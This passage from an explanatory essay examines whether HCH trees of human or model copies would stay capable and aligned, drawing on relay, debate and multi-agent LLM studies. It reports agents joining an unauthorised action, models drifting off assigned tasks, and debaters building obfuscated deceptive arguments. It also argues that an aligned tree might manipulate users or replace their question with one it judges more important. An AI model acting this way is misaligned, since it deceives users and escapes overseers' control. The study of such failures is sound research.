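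Collman's reply is persuasive about the copies' aims. Nobody in the Mill Street tree deceived the council, and a council that asked to see the record would find the notebooks in it. In Christiano's sense, the tree remained corrigible. But an honest mistake can do great harm if the question is whether a new AI system is safe to switch on. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that building a bureaucracy that reliably tells real solutions from fake ones is prohibitively difficult without a mature science of AI. The root would face the same difficulty, although that argument is not about HCH.

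Collman was less sure about systems trained to imitate the tree. It doesn't matter how much work perfect copies waste, but developers who had to pay for all the checking might do less of it, or lose to competitors who did less. He found this version of Wentworth's argument much more plausible.

### Designing a better institution

The copies don't have to work as a bureaucracy. A commenter suggested that they could spend 90% or 99% of their effort on designing institutions, monitoring one another's work and learning to reason better, and only the rest on the original question. Hardly any human project could devote so much effort to these things. Shah made a related point about AI systems built from many copies of one model. Designers could work out an elaborate procedure once for every copy to use, whereas a company has to teach its procedures to each new employee.

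Wentworth accepted Shah's point, but said that if so much depended on good procedures, proposals should make them more central and people should already be testing them on human groups. Ought had done some work of this kind. Wentworth was less impressed by the commenter's suggestion, because the tree would still have to do all the design work itself. He thought that designing institutions, monitoring them and improving how people reason was at least about as hard as the alignment problem.

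Shah pointed out that 100 rounds of training with two sub-questions per copy would approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ copies, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that someone would need a specific reason to expect the trend to reverse.

Shah and Wentworth also imagined trees made of themselves. Shah thought a coalition of Shahs would do much better than a single Shah, as long as they had time to develop a way of working together. Wentworth expected most Wentworths to decline to take part. He preferred a simulated society in which copies of him would form small teams, talk face to face, discuss their work on forums and offer rewards for solving problems. Collman thought strong HCH could support something like this if the copies passed labels to one another reliably, though he admitted that nobody could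 count on that.

Both were also more hopeful about copies who could run experiments. A copy that could inspect Mill Street during a storm would not have to choose between two reports. Wentworth still distrusted his own optimism, because he thought that most people would expect a bureaucracy made up of copies of themselves to work better than real ones, and that most of them would be wrong.

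## Experiments in which people worked in small pieces

Wentworth said that people should already be testing procedures for HCH on human groups. A few researchers have done something similar in studying factored cognition, in which people solve a problem through many small tasks and each person sees little of the whole. HCH can be useful on hard problems only if they can be solved this way.

### Ten minutes on a stranger's program

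*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment from the autumn of 2018 in which programmers took turns at a problem. Each player worked for ten minutes, then left their notes and code for a player who had not seen any of it. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a short program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

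Altogether, 103 volunteer programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, that player would have solved 32 problems in 48 hours. But nobody worked alone as a control, and many of the relays barely started, since only 25 of the 40 had more than five players in a row. Some of the failed relays also came close to a solution. On one problem, 13 attempts led to an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001.

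The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of one faulty line of code. The program kept a row of true-or-false marks for the digits of a number, and this line marked the first digit false when it should have been true. The players made good progress on the rest, but none of them found the mistake. They worked for almost seven hours in total, but no one had more than ten minutes to understand the problem, read the code and look for the error.

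One player later described sometimes opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading it took the whole ten minutes. They made the most progress when somebody had left a small job that made sense by itself. For one problem about prime numbers, an earlier player had noted that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number was prime, and they could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest. But they found bugs hard to hand over this way, because finding one often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

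The players gradually invented ways to cope. They labelled their notes and crossed out dead ends so that the next person would know what to skip, and some spent their turn tidying up. In at least one document, they wrote down a plan for tidying up regularly. But longer notes may not always help. Goldhaber and Evans mention an experiment in which people passed on limited advice about using a tool. Trying to explain why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps by discouraging them from experimenting.

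Every player could read the original problem and all the notes, so the relay resembles Kosoy's chain of sessions more than a tree. A copy with two weeks would probably find a faulty line of code, but could get stuck in the same way on a theory that takes a year to learn. Goldhaber did not think the experiment was strong evidence about factored cognition in general. The groups had found the puzzles hard, and he couldn't tell whether the difficulty came from the puzzles, the teams or the software.

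### Judging one step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people can recognise a bad argument when each of them sees only one step of it. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using several subclaims, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

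The judges saw only small parts of this. Some read the main claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others read one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. At least four judges assessed each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed. Ought also tried a shorter version, in which the quotations supported the main claim directly, and a version with no evidence at all.

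The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 judgements. With no evidence, the judges did no better than chance. When they had to choose between true and false, they were right about 20 of 51 claims.

Ought then had to decide how to combine the judgements, including how much a few doubtful judges should count. For each version, it looked for the rule that accepted the most true claims while ensuring that more than 80% of the accepted claims were true.

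| What the judges saw | Claims classified correctly | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 69% | 42% | 91% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy because Ought chose the rules after seeing the data. Under a simpler rule, a step passed if roughly three-quarters of its judges thought it more likely than not. That rule accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones, so it was right about 28 of the 49. Tossing a coin for each claim would do at least as well about one time in five. The results also don't show whether adding subclaims was better than going straight to the quotations.

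The judges noticed some bad arguments. Nine of the arguments for false claims contained a step that about a quarter of the judges who saw it rated less than 25% likely. Only one of the arguments for true claims contained such a step. But the judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing even the false claims.

Ought hoped that deeper trees would eventually do better. Requiring every step to pass makes this difficult, because each added step is another chance to reject a sound argument. If judges accept each sound step 85% of the time, independently, then an argument with four steps, about the average here, passes 52% of the time, and one with 20 steps passes 4%. More judges could raise the 85%, unless they tend to make the same mistakes.

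Many of the mistakes came from showing people so little text. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The reviewer had called the characters "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature adults. The full review contained several clues to this, including that one character was a college graduate. The second expert could show the judges only 200 characters of the review's text, and it was hard to find a passage that short that disproved the claim.

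Judges also failed to notice missing evidence, which contributed to eight of the nine wrong acceptances. In one case, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading, but none showed that the reviewer was glad because of its politics. The reviewer was actually glad that its artistic treatment of history was spreading. The second expert could only quote from the review, so they couldn't point out the gap. This is a small example of Wentworth's worry about questions that nobody in a hierarchy thinks to ask. Ought could fix it fairly easily by letting the second expert explain what is wrong.

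Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 wrong rejections. In six cases, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a small tree, a difficulty similar to the one Dai's translator faces. For example, one reviewer's paragraph about a film's heroine and the people who mistreat her was clearly favourable as a whole, but no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality.

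Ought listed many other weaknesses. Its employees wrote the claims and the arguments, knew what the experiment was for, and chose claims that suited the format. Some judges assessed several steps of the same argument, which gave them context they should not have had. The experiment also left out much of what copies in HCH would have to do, since people who had read the whole review divided up the arguments and the judges could not ask anyone questions.

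### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe a problem that better judges would not solve. They had pairs of people debate physics questions in front of a judge, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but were unlikely to work out the answer themselves.

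At first, the dishonest debaters gave vague answers, steered the debate away from their weak points, and changed what they meant by a word when it suited them. Barnes and Christiano added rules to stop this. For example, a debater who suspected the opponent of changing a word's meaning could question one of the opponent's teammates. The teammate had read the debate only up to the point where the word first appeared, so they could not know which meaning had since become convenient.

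These rules did not stop a dishonest debater from building a long argument out of plausible steps, at least one of which was wrong, without either debater knowing which. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and as far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they studied.

They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, the product of two large primes from Shah's example. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none. One of its two prime factors is smaller than its square root, so the debaters only need to argue about the numbers below that. The dishonest debater splits them into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to find the factor to know which.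 After ten rounds of halving, there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. A judge who checks one at random will get a true claim 1,023 times out of 1,024.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this argument would cause trouble in practice, because an honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build such an argument, a dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it supports their answer, then defend both points in the same way.

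A version in formal logic shows why this hides the flaw so well. A debater who wants to prove a false statement F picks a statement A that nobody can settle, then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, only the first assertion is false, because logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. If A is true, only the second is false. The debater can then split both assertions in the same way to get four, then eight, and so on. Exactly one is always false, and it could be any of them.

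Judges can't reject every long argument in which a single mistake would be fatal, because honest arguments often look like this too. Two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published each had about 20 or 30 steps and were still far from complete. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 60 independent steps should be only 55% sure that all of them are right. The dishonest debater can always say there must be a mistake somewhere.

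A commenter suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this kind. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but an expert may be suspicious because they have solved many similar problems and know which approaches tend to get messy. That is a good reason for suspicion, but it is hard to defend to someone without the same experience.

HCH has no dishonest debater, but the root has much the same problem as the judge. Suppose the root asks whether a new AI system is safe to switch on, and copies lower down divide the question into 1,024 parts. Every copy replies that their part is probably fine, and none of the replies looks suspicious. The root could receive the same replies if one part contained a fatal flaw that its copy didn't have time to find, and a root who trusted them would wrongly conclude that the system is safe. In the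 discussion of their post, Barnes and Christiano describe this as a division that includes questions nobody in the tree knows how to answer. It isn't always possible to tell such a division from a good one without working through the whole tree.

An unlimited tree could work through everything, including every possible factor of RSA-2048, but a tree of 1.1 billion sessions could not. A copy might also deceive without planning to, by dividing a question in a way that seemed to support an answer they already believed.

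Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if random checks would find its flaws. If one step in 1,024 is wrong, checking 100 steps at random finds the mistake about 10% of the time. If the argument fails only when a tenth of its steps are wrong, 100 checks would almost certainly find at least one of the mistakes that made it fail. They believed that many important decisions have no justification small enough or robust enough to check this way.

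Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, claim to repair this with a debate in which one AI divides a claim into parts and its opponent only estimates how likely each part is to be true, so that an honest opponent can defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw and with a comparable amount of computing. Their proof that an honest argument can win assumes that the first AI can answer every part and that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have only a small effect on the conclusion. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors later corrected.)

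The claim that most studies support a drug can be stable. If two-thirds of them do, a sixth of all the studies could turn out to be worthless without changing the majority. An argument that needs all 1,024 of its steps to be right is far less stable, because one wrong step overturns it. A tree that accepted only stable arguments would be safer, but it would also reject some true conclusions, which might include "This AI system has no dangerous flaw."

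### Strangers instead of copies

Researchers can copy a language model exactly, but experiments with people have to use strangers. This makes the task harder in some ways, because copies would understand one another's shorthand and approach a problem in the same way. That advantage may be smaller than it sounds, since the relay player said that taking over from other people felt a lot like returning to their own work after a break, when poor notes also slowed them down. Strangers also have an advantage over copies, because they are less likely to share blind spots.

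The experiments were also much smaller than HCH. Ought's arguments had at most two levels, and the relay was a single chain of people. A large tree could assign a hundred copies to every line of code, which would probably have been enough for the longest relay to succeed. It could also have problems that a small group would not, such as strong selection among billions of answers.

Practice might change the results too. Most of the relay players worked on only a few problems, and Goldhaber and Evans thought the players might learn to divide up the work better with more experience. In HCH, the person could practise for a year before the designers copied them. Nobody has tried anything similar with a group of people.

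None of the tasks put anyone's values at stake. Participants solved number puzzles, judged claims about film reviews and debated physics, and the dishonest debaters were playing a part. Nobody received a threat or had a reason to turn against the person they were helping. These experiments are evidence about how capable a tree might be, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would stay corrigible. The test Christiano suggested, in which a group tries to make decisions while keeping a simple idea from all its members, would come closer to testing corrigibility.

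## Language-model copies that pass messages to one another

Anyone with access to a language model can run a thousand exact copies of it, which nobody can do with a person. The copies have the same knowledge and blind spots, and all they know about their task is what they read. Their replies still vary because the software picks words partly at random. HCH might similarly include the random noise of a real brain.

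Unlike a person, a language model learns to write by predicting text from millions of people, and its developers then train it to be helpful and polite. Its copies may therefore pass on ideas that would bore most people, or drop ones that would fascinate them. Experiments on these copies are better evidence about what happens when identical readers pass text along than about which texts would spread among copies of a person.

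### Fifty retellings

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for something close to Steiner's attractors. They gave a model a text written by a person, passed the model's version to a fresh copy, and repeated this for 50 steps. Every copy in a chain had the same task, which was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, 20 starting texts and three tasks, or 1,800 chains in total. Software scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

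For each model, task and property, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts the final score from the starting score:

final = I + s × initial.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to the score I / (1 − s), which is the attractor's position. When s is positive, the attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose positivity is scored from −1 to 1, with I at 0.6 and s at 0.2, which puts the attractor at 0.75. A gloomy text that starts at −0.9 reaches 0.42 after 50 steps and 0.68 after another 50. A cheerful text that starts at 0.9 falls towards 0.75.

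Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every case, but a score that barely moved would also count as having one, with a strength near zero. The differences in strength are more informative. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost nothing. Copies drifted most when they continued a text, less when they took inspiration from it, and least when they rephrased it.

One starting text was a furious letter to a man who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times, it was still a letter ending a friendship, though a more polite one. After 50 continuations, it had become a loving tribute to a dead friend. In the experiments where people retold stories, the feeling survived while the details disappeared, but here the feeling reversed when the instructions allowed it.

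A copy in HCH who writes a sub-question is doing something new with the question they received, so the looser instructions are the better comparison. But that copy is also trying to solve a problem, which should limit the drift, and the models in these chains had no problem to solve. Training probably also contributed a lot to the polite ending. When the researchers compared models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, the training seemed to strengthen the pull towards harmless language.

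The experiment also shows why testing one copy is not enough. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. Designers of HCH who watched their chosen person work through a single session could similarly be misled about how a deep tree would behave.

The researchers also tried chains that combined these two models. The attractor often lay between the two models' own attractors, but not always. Mixing models can therefore move an attractor without removing it, and the new position is hard to predict from the individual models.

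### Two copies with nothing to do

In May 2025, Anthropic described a much stronger drift in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on tests of the model. Its researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most of the conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness. Some ended in emoji or empty space.

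Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" appeared in all but one of them. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic said it had not trained the model to do this.

This resembles the emotional style that Steiner worried about. Each copy answered warmth with slightly more warmth, and neither was inclined to change the subject. But both copies could see the whole conversation, so the comparison fits strong HCH better than weak HCH.

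The copies also had no question to answer, which makes the result weak evidence about a working tree. Anthropic's tests of alignment and corrigibility are more relevant, because they gave the model a specific task or role. It still drifted into the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of these conversations. In one, where an auditor tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, the model began by planning a criminal network and ended with fragments of Buddhist scripture. That drift happened to be harmless, but the model had stopped doing what it was asked to do.

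When Anthropic let the copies end their conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they hadn't reached the spiritual part. Short sessions should help HCH in the same way, but they don't completely solve the problem, because a copy who stops also hands over an answer, and the next reader can continue from there.

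### How many readers three copies are worth

Copies that stay on the task can still make the same mistake. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) used Hanabi to measure how often this happens. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. Each player secretly followed one of two conventions. Under one, a hint about colour meant "play the newest of these cards" and a hint about number meant "keep these cards". The other reversed these meanings.

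Language models read a record of the first two rounds of 250 games and guessed which convention each player was using. The researchers then asked how often three readers would all be wrong about the same player. The figures below cover only players who had received a hint, since the record contained no evidence about the others.

| Three readers | Chance that one is wrong | Chance that all three are wrong | Same chance if errors were independent | Equivalent number of independent readers |
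|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
| Different Claude models | 17.4% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |
| Different models, including GPT-5.4-mini | 20.4% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 1.63 |

The last column divides the logarithm of the chance that all three copies are wrong by the logarithm of the chance that one is wrong. For Opus 5.5, the best model, this is ln 0.090 / ln 0.115, or about 1.11, so the two extra copies added about as much protection as 0.11 of an independent reader.

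Opus 5.5, the more accurate model, gained very little from extra copies because its copies shared its remaining errors. When one sample from GPT-5.4-mini misread a player, three more samples all misread that player too 41% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 5.5. At its highest thinking setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), but it was no more accurate and its three copies were worth 1.10 readers.

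Every copy gets these questions wrong, and Christiano's model of reliability leaves them out. Improving the person in HCH could have the same effect. A year of practice might remove most of their careless slips without correcting their false beliefs, so votes among copies would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. But copies of a person would not have to guess from two rounds of a game, because they could ask for a third round or admit that they could not tell.

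Members of mixed teams failed together less often than copies of Opus 5.5 did, even though they were less accurate on average. But mixing removed only the errors specific to one model, and most of the shared failures came from situations that misled every model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

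*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a starker example, in which models that got the same multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often chose a different one. Some of the 15 were presumably weaker than the best, which would not happen among copies of one person. In the Mill Street drains example, the root had the same difficulty recognising a correct minority.

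People share errors too, so replacing one person with Kosoy's research community would not make the errors independent. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed a forecasting tournament with 6,608 participants and found that three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than forecasters with different training. But groups of three from the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were all wrong about 1.2 times as often as groups drawn from different teams. People may not have been assigned to teams at random, so this only suggests that seeing one another's forecasts led them to share more errors. If it did, that would be a problem for Christiano's proposal that copies talk before they vote.

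Shared errors can help or hurt, depending on the task. Suppose two copies each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If only one of them needs to be right, the answer fails 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% when they always err together. If both need to be right, it fails 36% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% when they always err together. Identical copies are therefore poorly suited to checking one another's work, but they may be well suited to work that fails if any part is wrong. They have this advantage only when the same cause, such as a false belief, spoils several parts at once, and not when the errors are independent, such as forgotten digits in separate sums.

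### False claims that spread

The Hanabi models did not read one another's guesses. When models do read one another's work, an error can also spread from one to another. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) follows a single false claim through a network of agents. Its two main quantities are the chance that an agent who reads the claim starts using it as a premise, and the rate at which agents drop it because they forget it, correct themselves or check it against something outside. The simple model of a spreading framing had a similar adoption chance, but a copy in HCH reads each answer once and then stops, so it has no later round in which to drop the claim.

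*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how agents adopt beliefs from one another. The chance of adoption followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. In the simple model, by contrast, every affected answer had the same chance of passing on the framing.

Consider a hypothetical rule in which each copy reads five answers and adopts a framing only if at least two of them use it. If 10% of the copies at the bottom have the framing, the share falls to 8%, 6%, 3%, 0.7% and less than 0.1% over the next five levels up. If 20% have it, the share rises to 26%, 39%, 65%, 95% and almost 100%. A framing that one copy picks up by chance would therefore disappear, while one that many copies pick up from the root's wording could spread to nearly all of them.

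The same paper found that a belief was harder to dislodge once established than to prevent. This is less of a worry for HCH, where nobody stays around to defend an old belief and the root can always start a fresh tree, than for Kosoy's long chain of sessions, where the notes remain. The paper also found that giving an agent a simple belief in advance could make it accept almost anything from others, or nothing at all. Human copies that accepted nothing from others would be safe from bad framings, but they would have no reason to consult one another.

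Passing work along can also remove errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) ran 500 chains in which models revised one another's answers, and counted hallucinations, which are fluent but unsupported claims. In chains of three agents, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, though the revisions also slightly reduced factual consistency and overall quality. This kind of checking protects HCH when a copy makes a random error. But the study used three different models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that copies of one model may be worse at noticing one another's errors, because agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots.

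Mixing models may not always slow the spread of bad ideas. *Contagion Networks* (2026) examined how preferences for particular problem-solving strategies passed between agents that evaluated one another. The preferences spread through groups of different models, while chains of identical models suppressed them. One possible explanation is that identical models already agree and have little to pass on, but they could still agree on something wrong. The result for mixed groups rests on only four runs, and it concerns preferences for strategies, which may not affect the quality of the answers.

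*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared groups built from one family of models with mixed groups, and tested a defence that adjusts how much agents trust one another according to checks on their claims. In the mixed group, the defence reduced the hallucination rate from 11.8% to 7.2% and the reproduction number, a measure borrowed from epidemiology, from 1.08 to 0.81. A false claim tends to spread when this number is above one and to die out when it is below one. The paper attributes the improvement to adjusting trust, not to mixing models alone.

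The defence worked less well once more than 30% of the checks were wrong, which is the same kind of threshold as in the model of a spreading framing. In HCH the checkers would be copies of the person they were checking, so a belief they all shared would pass every check.

Ideas that spread between agents can also affect what they do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages in July 2026 joined an unauthorised action. The closest match in HCH is an idea that leads copies to break a sensible commitment. The incident is a poor match for a malign subcomputation, whose members do not share its goal, because agents joined after recognising that the action was outside their task. The comparison with HCH is limited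 because training had shaped what these agents were trying to achieve, and a careful and decent person might never have had the same motive.

### Agents that lose track of the task

Most failures in groups of agents are much more mundane. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven systems that divide tasks among several agents. With six expert annotators, they identified 14 ways these systems fail and sorted them into three categories. The latest version of the paper covers 1,642 records of the systems at work, most labelled by a language model.

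| Source of the failure | Share of failures | What goes wrong | Similar failure in HCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 44% | Agents misread the task or break its rules because the instructions or the structure are poor | The root asks about a flood wall when the drains are to blame |
| Coordination | 32% | Agents communicate or work together badly | The copy who read the notebooks does not mention the drains |
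| Checking | 24% | The system stops too early or accepts a bad result | Nobody notices a forgotten digit |

These figures are shares of the failures, so they don't measure how often the systems fail. A system that failed on one task in a thousand could have the same shares as one that failed on half its tasks.

They are still relevant to the argument between Dai and Wentworth about whether shared goals would be enough. These agents have no careers or budgets to protect, yet coordination accounted for about a third of the failures. That supports Wentworth's view that much of the difficulty is getting information to whoever needs it. A defender of HCH could reply that the agents were less capable than a careful person. This is probably part of the explanation, but Cemri and colleagues also found that better organisation improved results with the same model, which fits Shah's point about working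 out procedures in advance.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one case in which agents working in sequence had to estimate a probability. The later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The root would make the same mistake if it trusted 1,024 reports that each part of a design was probably fine.

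In another case, the agents criticised one another's estimates, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Copies in separate branches of an HCH tree would not face this pressure because they never hear from one another. If designers let copies confer, they could face it again, and the copy who had noticed the drains might decide not to mention them.

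## Would a perfectly built tree do what its person wants?

Groups of AI agents often lose track of a task by accident, but a copy in HCH might also leave a question unanswered on purpose. A commenter on Udell's essay imagined a person who knows that answering "42" will save the world and that any other answer will doom it. When someone asks the tree for the capital of France, the root answers "42" because a decent person would save the world rather than answer the question.

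The commenter admitted that the example was contrived. But no copy in this tree has lapsed, given in to a threat or forgotten the question. The user still doesn't know the capital of France because the root did what its person would want.

### A more important question

Less extreme versions of this could come up often. Suppose answering the user's question would do some good, but answering the best question the tree can think of would do a thousand times as much. The commenter expected a tree that shared the user's values to answer the better question. The tree could try to answer both, but 100,000 other questions might be more important than the user's.

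Collman made a similar argument about debate in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*. In his example, a judge has to pick the best answer to "What is 2 + 2?" One debater says "4". The other describes a practical way to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe and argues that choosing this answer would be best for the world. A judge who cares mainly about consequences may well choose it. If answers have a maximum length, such a judge is deciding which message within that limit would do the most good, and the user's question will rarely affect the choice.

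A reader pointed out that the judge could learn from both answers and still mark "4" as correct. But the judge's choice also trains the debaters, so Collman thought the judge might pick the other answer to get more answers like it. Users could also wait and ask about important matters later, but Collman replied that waiting could lose an enormous amount. He roughly guessed that each second wasted on the way to reducing existential risk loses, on average, ten million stars that people might otherwise have reached.

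Collman thought the argument was less clear-cut for HCH, which has no debaters competing to win over a judge. The root could also write "Paris" and add the more important advice underneath. The "42" example rules this out by making every other answer disastrous, and a strict limit on answer length could have the same effect.

Udell argued that if the person would not deliberately mislead us, HCH would not either. The commenter compared this to assuming that someone who receives a trillion dollars will never do anything they wouldn't have done before. Their values may stay the same, but their plans will change because they can do so much more. Someone with a million years of work to draw on may foresee a disaster the user doesn't, and may think there is no time to persuade the user honestly.

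This makes it risky to treat HCH as a tool. The user in the loan example would have objected on reading the full record, while a user who read the record behind "42" would presumably be grateful. But neither could tell from the answer alone which kind of tree they had. The commenter pointed out that if people would sometimes want an aligned tree to manipulate them, finding that a tree has manipulated someone does not prove that it is misaligned.

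Copies have less reason to deceive each other in this way. A copy who discovers something more important than their question can tell the copy above, who has the same values and will probably agree. The root is the only copy who writes to somebody with different values, and no other copy reads the root's answer before it goes out.

### Keeping the tree on task

Udell hoped for a "meek" research assistant that would work on whatever people asked, even if they asked the wrong questions. Badly chosen questions, such as those about politics, could wait for the better system that the assistant helped to design.

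The commenter didn't object to a meek assistant, but had seen no argument that HCH would be one. The usual reason to trust the tree is that it does what a trustworthy person would do. If designers want it to stay on task when that person wouldn't, it has to stop imitating the person, and they need another reason to trust it.

If designers rejected any answer that strays from the question, they would get more answers that stick to it, but they wouldn't change what the person wants to achieve. A root who believed that only "42" could save the world would look for a permitted way to say it, perhaps by recommending 42 places to visit in Paris. The commenter compared rejecting such answers to "boxing", or trying to contain a powerful AI by restricting what it can do.

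The tree may not be able to finish its work before the stakes become so high, because few answers could matter more than the design of that better system. The commenter thought the person might go very quickly from having no reason to depart from the task to having an obvious one, just as the tree was reaching the result its designers wanted. Even if the new AI took years to build, that would make little difference, because the root could foresee its effects.

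Collman considered several remedies for debate that would also apply to HCH. Designers could choose someone who follows rules whatever the consequences. But a good argument might persuade that person to care about consequences, and users might not want advice from someone so inflexible. Allowing only yes-or-no answers would mostly solve the problem in practice, but it would also stop the root from pointing out that a question rests on a mistake. If a council asked whether a two-metre wall was high enough for Mill Street, the root could not tell it that the problem was the drains.

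Collman was somewhat more hopeful about debates in which each judge sees only one step. A judge who read the conclusion "You should break the rules" without the argument for it would probably ignore it. A root who could read only ten words would be similarly hard to persuade that "42" mattered, but would also lose most of what makes a person's judgement valuable.

### "Just a bunch of humans"

Hubinger has made one of the most direct arguments that HCH is a safe target. A model's loss measures how far it falls short of the target. Hubinger calls a target outer aligned if every model with the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what people want.

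Hubinger thinks the best possible model matters, even though no real one will match it, because of Goodhart's law. A measure that works well for weak systems often stops tracking the real goal when stronger systems optimise for it. This is less likely if the model with the lowest possible loss is safe, although a model could still go wrong before reaching that loss.

In imitative amplification, the ideal is HCH itself. Hubinger contrasts this with approval-based amplification, which trains a model to give answers that a person assisted by the model would approve of. Its ideal is a tree in which such models sit between the people, so each person receives answers chosen to win their approval. In debate, the ideal is superhuman argument in front of a human judge, and Hubinger thinks it would be extremely difficult to be confident that this is safe. He describes HCH as "just a bunch of humans"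 and thinks there is a strong case that a group of people would be aligned if designers can instruct them not to do things like run arbitrary programs.

A commenter replied that human society is also a bunch of humans. However, many of society's failures happen because people want different things, which shouldn't be true of copies of one person. But people who want the same thing can still go wrong together. A family can spend a day on a trip that nobody wanted because each of them thought the others did. Copies could also spend a million sessions on a topic because each assumes that the copy who asked about it had a good reason.

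In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky says that getting from good parts to a good whole requires some further assumption. In Hubinger's case, the instructions have to supply that assumption. Another commenter thought the instructions would also have to forbid copies from searching for the text that would get the most approval. This commenter worried that HCH might be unable to solve many problems without that kind of search, and suspected that writing rules that kept the tree both safe and highly capable could take a lot more alignment research.

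*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* makes a bolder claim than Hubinger's. It assumes imitations so accurate that no test using up to 10³⁰ computer operations could distinguish their output from the real person's, and proposes a way to build a provably aligned superintelligence from large organisations of them. Accurate imitation would reduce approximation errors, but Yudkowsky's objection would still apply.

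Someone discussing Hubinger's argument pointed out that anyone could make HCH safe by telling the people in it to answer only simple arithmetic questions. The claim that HCH is aligned therefore means little unless it specifies how capable the tree has to be. Hubinger agreed, and said he meant that a tree of actual people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak to compete with other AI systems than to be misaligned. He also doubts that copies who can read only very short messages could do much, so he can't rely on message limits to keep out dangerous arguments.

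### Trying to help and succeeding

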